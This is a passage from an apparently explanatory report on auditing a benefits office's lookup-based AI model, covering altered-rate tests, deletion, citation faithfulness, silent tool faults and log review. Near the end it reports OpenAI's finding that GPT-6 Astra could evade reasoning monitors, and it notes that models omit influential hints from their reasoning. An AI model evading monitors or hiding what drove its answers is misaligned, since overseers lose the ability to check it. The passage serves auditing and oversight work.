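The altered value should also reach the model as a lookup result, as it normally would. Yang and colleagues presented the same false content as a tool result, as information from the user, and under a heading in the context. For web search, the models accepted it at similar rates, except that they accepted it more often under the heading. For a program that did arithmetic, they accepted false results much more often when these came from the tool. Pasting an altered value into the prompt could therefore give a misleading result. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) describes a cleaner design, which keeps the prompt, the tools and the number of permitted steps fixed and changes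 only what the tool returns. At the benefits office, that means editing only the test copy of the table.

Rates change every year, and the evidence on how models handle changing facts is contradictory. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predict their behaviour better than a fact's popularity does. The weights may contain several versions of such a fact, for example if the model has read three different years' rates for one allowance. But in the tests by Yang and colleagues, models used false search results more often for fast-changing facts than for permanent ones. The two studies used different measures, and the second result may also reflect questions about recent events, where a model has no current answer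 in its weights to conflict with the search results. An office can't tell from these studies how its own assistant will behave, so the auditor has to test it on real rates.

### Two hundred altered rates

Suppose the assistant writes the figures in its answers itself, and the auditor runs 200 trials in a test copy that no claimant can reach. In each trial, the auditor changes one weekly rate, for example from 96.10 to 97.35, asks the assistant about it, confirms in the log that the lookup returned the changed rate, and restores the table. The office has 60 allowances, each with one weekly rate for single people and one for couples. That makes 120 rates, so the auditor tests some of them twice, with a different wording and a different change.

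In 184 trials, the answer has the altered rate. That is 92%, but another 200 trials would give a slightly different figure. With $n = 200$ trials, an observed share of $\hat p = 0.92$ and $z = 1.96$, a standard formula for the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

which gives about 87% to 95%. The true uncertainty is a little larger, because two trials on the same rate are not independent.

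If the office answers 5,000 questions about rates each month, about 250 to 650 of the answers would not follow the table, even though every one of them could have a lookup in the log.

The 16 answers that did not follow the altered table need a closer look, because they can have different causes. The model's training ended last year, so a figure from its memory should be last year's rate. The results might be:

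| Answer | Trials | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| last year's rate, such as 92.40 | 9 | the model's memory, as no permitted source has this figure |
| this year's real rate, such as 96.10 | 3 | a guidance page that repeats the rate, or a calculation from last year's rate and the announced rise |
| some other figure | 1 | a slip in copying or arithmetic |
| no figure, with advice to contact staff | 3 | the model noticed a conflict |

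Only the first nine are clear cases of answering from memory. The guidance page can be fixed simply by removing the figure. The three refusals are awkward but harmless, since nobody got a wrong rate.

The alteration itself can also cause some failures. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced familiar names in documents with invented ones and found that models reasoned less accurately about the altered documents. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced names rose towards a half, then partly recovered when all the names were invented. A mixture of familiar and unfamiliar material seems especially confusing. This probably matters more for a question about eligibility that combines several pages than for one about a single rate, which takes little reasoning. The auditor should also ask each question with the unaltered table, because if the model gets that wrong too, the alteration was not the cause.

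An average can also hide a large difference between allowances. Suppose a closed-book test shows that the model can recite last year's rate in 50 of the 200 trials, and 12 of the 16 failures are among them:

| Can the model recite last year's rate? | Trials | Answers that follow the altered table | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 50 | 38 | 76% |
| no | 150 | 146 | 97% |

The allowances a model remembers are likely to be the well-known ones, and claimants probably ask about those most. If the remembered allowances account for 60% of real questions, the share of live answers that follow the table is about $0.6 \times 76\% + 0.4 \times 97\% \approx 84\%$, not 92%. The auditor should therefore weight the trials by how often claimants ask about each allowance.

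The 184 successes don't show that the weights are free of old rates, because in 38 of them the model could have recited last year's figure but used the table. It might stop using the table after an update or a prompt change, so the office should repeat the test after either.

### Choosing a believable alteration

If the auditor changes 96.10 to 9,610.00, the model may reject the new value, which would be sensible, but it might accept 97.35. In the web search tests, models used a plausible false answer almost twice as often as an invented or implausible one. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the less plausible a passage was, the more the models relied on memory. When GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages that contradicted its memory than with passages that agreed with it.

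The arithmetic tests show more directly how the size of an error affects whether models accept it. Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided the correct result of a calculation by a factor, sometimes reversing the sign. Models used the false result in 35.5% of cases when the factor was between 1.01 and 2, and in 24.5% when it was between about 2 and 101. They also accepted false results more often when the sign was right. Even on calculations they could do correctly without a tool, they accepted about half of the false results that had the right sign.

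A test with absurd values would therefore make the assistant look less dependent on the table than it is in ordinary use. If the change is very small, such as from 96.10 to 96.15, and the assistant answers "about 96", the auditor can't tell which figure it used.

A change of a few per cent avoids both problems. The altered rate also shouldn't match last year's rate, because then an answer from memory would look like a success. It shouldn't match another allowance's rate either, because then the auditor couldn't tell whether the figure came from the wrong row. The auditor could add a separate set of absurd values to test how the assistant handles a clerk's serious typing errors.

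A model that compares the table with its memory might reject a rate of 9,610.00, which could please the office, but it may also reject a correct rate after an unusually large rise. Yang and colleagues found that agents told to verify tool results accepted fewer false ones and largely kept their accuracy when the results were right. That instruction is useful on the open web, but at the benefits office it could encourage the assistant to prefer its memory to the official table. Ordinary software can check new rates for typing errors, so the model should just repeat what the table contains.

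### Deleting an entry

Sometimes the office has to remove a fact altogether and needs to know whether the model can still state it. Zhao's and Feldman's groups both tested this with TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions on each. Since the authors don't exist, a model can't have read about them before the test. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 questions and answers.
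2. They train a second model, the *retain model*, without the part that the first model will have to forget. In these tests, that part was 5% of the data, or 200 questions.
3. They make the first model forget those 200 answers.
4. A statistical test compares how the two models respond to the 200 questions. A *p-value* above 0.05 means that it found no clear difference between them.
5. The researchers check that the first model still does well on the other invented authors, on real authors and on general facts.

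For a model that looks facts up, the third step is only to delete entries from the store. Zhao and colleagues started from an existing model with about a billion weights, and Feldman and colleagues from their web-trained Co-LMLM. In both cases, the p-value was above 0.05 and the models kept their other knowledge. Both groups compared deletion with negative preference optimisation, which trains a model further to avoid the unwanted answers. That method damaged some of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

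The results are encouraging for facts that a model has looked up from the start. The invented authors are an easy case, however, because the researchers controlled every text that mentioned them and could mark each fact. Last year's rate may be on hundreds of web pages that a model has already been trained on. Deleting the rate from the table would not remove what the model learned from those pages.

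A p-value above 0.05 also means only that the test did not detect a difference; one may still exist. A model that still remembered 2 of the 200 answers would probably pass, because its overall results would hardly change. But those two answers would matter very much to a person who had asked the office to delete her data. For a single deletion request, the auditor should ask the model directly about each deleted fact, in several formats, with lookups on and off.

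Deletion also shows what a model does when it has no evidence. In an example from *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), two systems read that Mara Lin founded a museum, along with evidence of her birthplace, and both correctly named the city. When the researchers removed the birthplace, their trained system replied that the evidence identified the founder but did not give her birthplace. They present this as an illustration, not as proof that the system usually behaves this way. Lin is invented, so the model had no memory of her to fall back on, whereas it would have a memory of a real rate.

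By default, Co-LMLM carries on writing when it finds no entry, instead of reporting that the entry is missing. After deleting a rate, the office should therefore check that the assistant says it has no rate, as well as checking that the deleted figure no longer appears.

### Working out a deleted fact

A model may be able to infer a deleted fact from the entries that remain. Suppose the office deletes the single rate of 96.10, but the table still has a couple's rate of 153.76 and, according to a guidance page, couples receive 1.6 times the single rate. The model can then calculate $153.76 / 1.6 = 96.10$, even if its weights never contained that figure.

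TOFU would not reveal this, because it measures forgetting against the retain model. If the retain model could infer an answer from the remaining data, a model that had forgotten perfectly could too, and the two would still match. The benchmark therefore tests whether deleting an entry works as well as never having had it, which may not be enough to make the fact unavailable. TOFU also removes everything about an author at once, so few clues about that author remain. Real records are more connected, so a claimant's deleted address might still be inferred from her partner's record.

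An auditor can test whether the deleted answer can still be inferred by giving the remaining entries to a model that never saw the deleted one and asking it to work out the answer. If the model succeeds, the office would have to delete more, such as the couple's rate or the rule about 1.6 times. Claimants need both, so the office may have to decide how much useful information it is willing to lose.

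### Correct and faithful citations

Many assistants add a citation to each claim, but the model may not have taken the claim from the cited source. A citation is *correct* if the source supports the claim, and *faithful* only if the model also took the claim from that source. Wallat and colleagues drew this distinction in 2024. They used the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model answers from memory and then finds a source that agrees.

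Most citation scores measure only correctness. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, use a typical one:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{cited documents that support their claims}}{\text{all cited documents}}.$$

The judge is a language model and, like GopherCite's human judges, it gives full marks to a remembered fact with a suitable citation. When Wen and colleagues removed important details from users' questions, the agents relied more on what they had learned in training when writing searches. The answers met users' needs less well, but citation precision did not change significantly.

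Precision also leaves out claims without citations. A second score, *citation recall*, measures the share of claims that a citation supports. On one benchmark, the system in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* had a precision of 83.40% and a recall of 73.51%. A rival system had lower precision (81.19%) but higher recall (75.49%). An auditor needs both scores, because a system could otherwise improve its precision by citing only its safest claims. Even high scores on both would not show where the claims came from.

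To test faithfulness, the auditor has to alter the cited source. Suppose the rate table and a guidance page both give 96.10, and the assistant cites the guidance page. The auditor changes the figure on that page to 97.35 and repeats the question:

| What the auditor alters | Reply | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| guidance page only | 97.35 | the citation is faithful |
| guidance page only | 96.10 | the figure came from the table or from memory |
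| page and table | 97.35 | the figure came from one of the two sources |
| page and table | 96.10 or 92.40 | the figure came from memory or from a source the auditor missed |

Sources that repeat each other make the result harder to interpret. If the auditor deleted the figure from the guidance page instead of changing it, the model could find it in the table and give the same answer, even if the original answer came from the page. Changing one source at a time and then both together usually shows which of them the answer depends on, but takes several runs for each claim. The auditor would therefore normally test a sample of claims, concentrating on those that matter most to claimants.

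Eligibility rules need more care than figures, because the model paraphrases them. The auditor could change "fewer than 16 hours a week" to "fewer than 18 hours a week" in the guidance and see whether the explanation changes to match. A different answer is not enough by itself to show that the model relied on the guidance, since models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so the auditor also needs to try edits that reword the guidance without changing the rule.

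*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* includes such a check. Its system kept the right answer after 92.21% of rewordings, so it failed after about 8% of these harmless edits. Suppose an assistant at the benefits office also changed its answer after 8% of harmless edits. If it changed its answer after only 10% of edits to the rule itself, the auditor would have little evidence that it was using the guidance. If it changed to the new rule after 90% of those edits, the auditor could be much more confident that the guidance had shaped the answers.

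## What a complete log does not show

Suppose the benefits office's log is complete, its sources are correct, and the assistant no longer answers from memory after a lookup. Claimants can still get wrong answers, and an official who reads the log may find nothing wrong with it.

### Searching for what the model already expects

A claimant writes, "I look after my mother and have cut my hours. What can I claim?" The assistant looks up the rate and earnings limit of the home care allowance and explains both correctly. But after the model's training ended, the government introduced a separate payment for carers who reduce their working hours. The payment is in the table, and the assistant never looks for it. The answer came from the table, but the model's weights determined which lookups the assistant made, and the log has no entry for the lookup it should have made.

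Wen and colleagues measured where the words of a search come from, using a method they credit to a manuscript called *Hawkeye*. Software assigns each token of a query to the first of four sources that contains it: the user's question, the agent's earlier queries, the documents it has retrieved, or none of these. Tokens in the last group are *untraced* and probably come from the weights. If the office's guidance pages had a free-text search, the assistant might write the first query below straight away, and the second only after reading a page that mentions the new payment:

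| Query | From the claimant | From retrieved text | Untraced |
|---|---|---|---|
| home care allowance earnings limit mother | mother | none | home, care, allowance, earnings, limit |
| reduced hours payment mother | hours, mother | reduced, payment | none |

When the researchers removed details from the questions given to three research agents, the untraced share rose in most cases. The rise was most consistent when the question no longer specified a time, place or group of people. The agents also found more new documents, but did not take more of their later search terms from those documents. A claimant who can't describe her situation precisely may therefore get a search that depends more on the model's assumptions.

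The method only matches words, so a high untraced share is a reason to look more closely, not proof of a fault. "Home care" is a sensible translation of "look after my mother", but it counts as untraced. A word the model took from memory counts as traced if it also appears in a retrieved document.

Guessing can also help a search. In an example from Chen and colleagues, who built the AgentIR search tool, an agent was looking for a musician from a country that joined the EU in 1995. The musician's famous work belonged to a genre with a "euphoric finale". The agent guessed from memory that the country was Sweden, Finland or Austria and that the genre was progressive house, and both guesses were right. But its query was only "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", so a log of queries would contain neither guess. AgentIR searches with the agent's reasoning as well as its query, so an office that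 used it would need to log both.

An agent can keep a wrong guess despite evidence against it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents that start with a wrong idea to agents that don't. In one example, both agents opened evidence against the idea and still gave different answers.

Expectations may also affect when an agent stops. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave four agents data to analyse. When an intermediate result pointed to harm, all four ran more commands if the subject was vaccination than if it was alcohol. When the result pointed to no effect, three of the four ran more for alcohol. These agents were running analyses, not lookups, but an assistant might likewise stop searching once the table matches what it expected.

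The office can reduce the problem by letting ordinary software choose some of the lookups. For any question about caring, the software could retrieve every entry in the register's caring category, whatever the model requests. The evidence for this is only indirect. *SearchAtlas* (2026) examined 1,350 searches by five agent set-ups and found that correct answers tended to involve less reliance on unverified prior knowledge, though some agents relied on memory and happened to be right. The assistant could also ask the claimant for more detail, but agents in the tests by Wen and colleagues usually didn't notice that anything was missing, so the software would have to prompt the assistant to ask.

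### Lookups that fail without an error

A tool can report success and still return the wrong value. Suppose a couple asks about home care and the model writes `lookup(home care, weekly rate, couple)`, but a fault makes the lookup software ignore the last value and return the rate for a single person, 96.10. The table is correct and the gate was right to allow the call, so the log accurately records a correct request and the wrong figure it returned.

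Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested how well agents recover from such faults. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. In each test with a fault, a tool the agent needed either returned an error message or returned data in the right format with the wrong content, such as a negative stock count. A temporary fault affected only the first call, while a permanent one kept recurring. An agent recovered if it retried successfully, found another route or, where no route existed, stopped. These are the average recovery rates of nine models whose prompt had warned them that tools might fail:

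| What the tool returned | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| an error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| plausible but corrupted data | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview completed 71% of tasks when there was no fault. When data was temporarily corrupted, it completed about 7% without the warning and 43% with it. Among open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points on ordinary tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery.

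In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. The agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Instructing two of the models to check every result made no clear difference.

Yet in these tests, one corrupted value hardly affected the system's final state. Runs with the fault ended in the same state as a fault-free run in 60.4% of cases, while two fault-free runs matched in only 63.3%. The fault in Kraishan's tests occurred once and changed only what the agent read, which may explain why the results differ from ToolMaze's. The benefits office's assistant tells claimants what it reads, so a corrupted value could still misinform them even if the final state is unaffected.

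Silent faults are common in real services. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent 15 public research databases requests containing plausible mistakes, and 11 processed at least one without reporting an error. Some ignored a misnamed filter and returned counts up to 691 times too large.

The best remedy so far is to have the surrounding software check the result and withhold it if the check fails. Dip and colleagues' system, SilentGuard, runs extra queries whose results have to agree. If $N$ is the number of records that meet a condition, then

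$$N(A \text{ and } B) + N(A \text{ and not } B) = N(A).$$

Suppose a catalogue has 400 human samples and ignores the filter for sex. It returns 400 for female samples and 400 for all the others, which makes 800, so the software knows that the filter did not work. The researchers then compared different responses to a failed check. For seven open-weight models, these were the shares of wrong answers when a tool had a silent fault:

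| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| no check at all | 74.0% |
| warn the model | 70.1% |
| warn the model and let it answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| withhold the value | 1.7% |

The models often detected the warning but still gave the number. SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mainly by declining to answer, and it misses any fault that leaves its sums consistent. When Dip and colleagues gave agents slightly wrong documentation for nine real databases, the agents using SilentGuard still gave wrong answers 21.3% of the time, down from 89.8% without it.

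Warnings can work better if they suggest something else to try. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) flagged suspicious results and listed other tools that could do the same job. On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks, average completion across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, removing the list eliminated the gain. The benefits office has only one official table, so it can't offer a second tool. It can have the table return the row's labels with each figure, and withhold the figure if the model requested "couple" but the row is for "single".

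### Returned, opened and used

If a search returns ten guidance pages, the log lists all ten, and an auditor could easily assume the assistant read them. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, September 2026) is an audit that separates the documents an agent finds from those it opens. Li and Zhao gave an agent 540 questions, each describing one scientific paper for the agent to identify.

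At every turn, Li and Zhao's software saved a *checkpoint* containing the agent's situation (such as its candidate papers and earlier queries), its next action, the result, and the tokens and time used. After the runs, they checked whether the right paper had appeared in the search results and whether the agent had tried to search the paper's text. The table counts any such attempt as opening the paper, even if the search found nothing useful.

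| How the agent searched | Right answer | Wrong, paper never returned | Wrong, returned but not opened | Wrong, opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with the whole question as its query | 96 | 333 | 67 | 44 |
| with its own keywords | 133 | 64 | 277 | 66 |
| with keywords and forced reading | 133 | 62 | 273 | 71 |

(One run with forced reading failed without leaving a record.)

With keywords, the search returned the right paper for 476 of the 540 questions, but in 277 of those cases the agent never opened it and answered wrongly. Even when the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent left it unopened in 83 of 175 cases. In all 277 failures, the agent took at least one more step after the paper appeared in the results. In eight of its right answers, the agent named a paper it had never opened. A log that recorded only search results would make those answers look as well supported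 as the others.

Forced reading was meant to fix this. After each search, if the agent tried to search again or answer without opening a paper, the software opened the highest-ranked unread one. The agent made 27.4% more attempts to read, but it opened the right paper for only 199 questions, up from 191. Sixty answers changed from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong, so its accuracy did not change. Li and Zhao ran each version only once, with one model, so they cannot separate the effect of forced reading from chance. They had also added the right papers to the collection, so an ordinary search might return them less often.

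The log could record the pages a search returned separately from the pages whose text entered the model's context, and the assistant could be allowed to cite only the second group. This would prevent citations to unopened pages, but not wrong answers. Even an opened page may not have affected the answer, and an auditor can test this only by altering the page and checking whether the answer changes.

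### Two correct facts and a wrong conclusion

A claimant who earns 640 a month asks whether she can get the home care allowance. The assistant looks up the earnings limit, 151.00, and opens a guidance page that explains that the limit applies to average weekly earnings. Both facts are correct. The model then divides 640 by 4, gets 160, and replies that she earns more than the limit of 151.00 and can't claim. But twelve months have 52 weeks, not 48:

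$$\frac{640 \times 12}{52} \approx 147.69.$$

She is below the limit, and the mistake costs her 96.10 a week.

The model made the error in a division it did without a tool, so nothing recorded it. The log has two permitted calls with correct results. The rule that holds back sums of money doesn't catch the error, because the only sum in the reply is 151.00, which the software inserted. The assistant would also pass a substitution test. If an auditor raised the limit to 165.00 in a test copy, the assistant would tell the user that she qualifies, because its answer depends on the table.

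An auditor can try to reconstruct such steps afterwards. *SearchAtlas* turns a search into a graph that connects each query to the earlier results behind it, using connections that a language model proposes. A coherent graph does not guarantee a correct answer, since some of the wrong answers had coherent graphs in which all the evidence supported the wrong target.

Information can also disappear between calls. When a conversation grows too long, many systems replace its older parts with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the summaries kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. If a claimant mentions her partner early on and the summary omits him, the assistant may look up the single rate, and the log will show a valid call. In the same tests, extracting the constraints separately and keeping them in the context preserved most of them.

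The faulty step is hard to find later. Shah and Kathrotia cite another study in which the best of three methods identified it in only 14.2% of failure logs. Their own software also records what enters and leaves each summary. In 240 runs with deliberate faults, it caught violations that a log of tool calls missed, although they designed the test themselves.

The surest way to prevent the earnings mistake is to have ordinary software do the calculation instead of the model. The assistant could call `check_earnings(home care, 640, monthly)`, and the software would convert the amount, compare it with the limit and log each step. Engineers can test the program on cases with known answers before any claimant uses it. This works only for rules that someone can write as a program. Whether a person "regularly" provides care is a matter of judgement, and the assistant should pass that question to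 a member of staff.

### The model's written reasoning as evidence

The model's written reasoning might fill some of these gaps. If the assistant had written "640 / 4 = 160", an official could have found the mistake in seconds. But such reasoning is often incomplete. Kraishan cites research in which models only sometimes mentioned the hints that had influenced them. The log is better evidence of which calls the model made, but it contains almost nothing about why.

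Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. *Monitorability* is how well someone can tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing. The documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

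In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI concludes that the model could evade the monitors that read its reasoning. It bases this largely on tests in which researchers told the model to evade them, an instruction nobody would give a benefits assistant. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But OpenAI suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning, and looking up a benefit rate is such a task.

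The office should still keep the reasoning, in a store with restricted access, and investigate any wrong steps in it. But the answer may be unsound even if the reasoning has no visible mistake. An auditor can also test a particular step by changing 160 to 148 in a copy of the reasoning and letting the model continue. If the answer is still that the claimant earns too much, the division probably did not decide it.

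### How much a reviewer can catch

Somebody eventually has to read the records, and people do catch faults that software misses. Panthi and Abdelfattah cite a report on one system in which people reading the output were the first to catch 70% of the silent failures. But they can read only a small part of a busy log. If a fault affects 1 call in 500 and a reviewer examines 200 calls at random, the chance of seeing at least one faulty call is

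$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{500}\right)^{200} \approx 0.33.$$

With 5,000 calls a month, about ten would be faulty, and a reviewer who checked 200 calls would have a two-in-three chance of missing them all. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would take about 1,500 reviews. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. If half of the faulty calls look normal, as a single person's rate might in answer to a couple's question, the chance of spotting a fault in 200 reviews falls to about 18%.

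Choosing the calls deliberately can make finding the fault much more likely. Suppose the fault affects every lookup of one rarely requested rate. The office has 120 weekly rates, so a reviewer who examines one call for each will reach the faulty one, with 80 reviews left.

Software can also pick out suspicious calls. In one test, Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector flagged 79.6% of silently faulty results and 1.39% of sound ones. At those rates, it would flag about 8 of the office's 10 faulty calls and 69 of the 4,990 sound ones. The reviewer could read all 77, and about one in ten would be faulty, compared with one in 500 in a random sample.

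The detector is much weaker on faults that its rules don't cover, catching only 46% of them when the faults were modelled on real incidents. When Dip and colleagues tried the same kind of rules on wrong counts, the rules flagged 3.5% of the faulty runs and 6.2% of the sound ones. A reviewer who read only flagged runs would have found fewer faulty ones than a reviewer who read the same number of runs chosen at random, so the office should keep part of the sample random.

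The reviewer should sample whole conversations as well as calls. The log contains no faulty call for the carer who never heard about the new payment, so a reviewer can find the omission only by starting from her question and working out what the assistant should have looked up.
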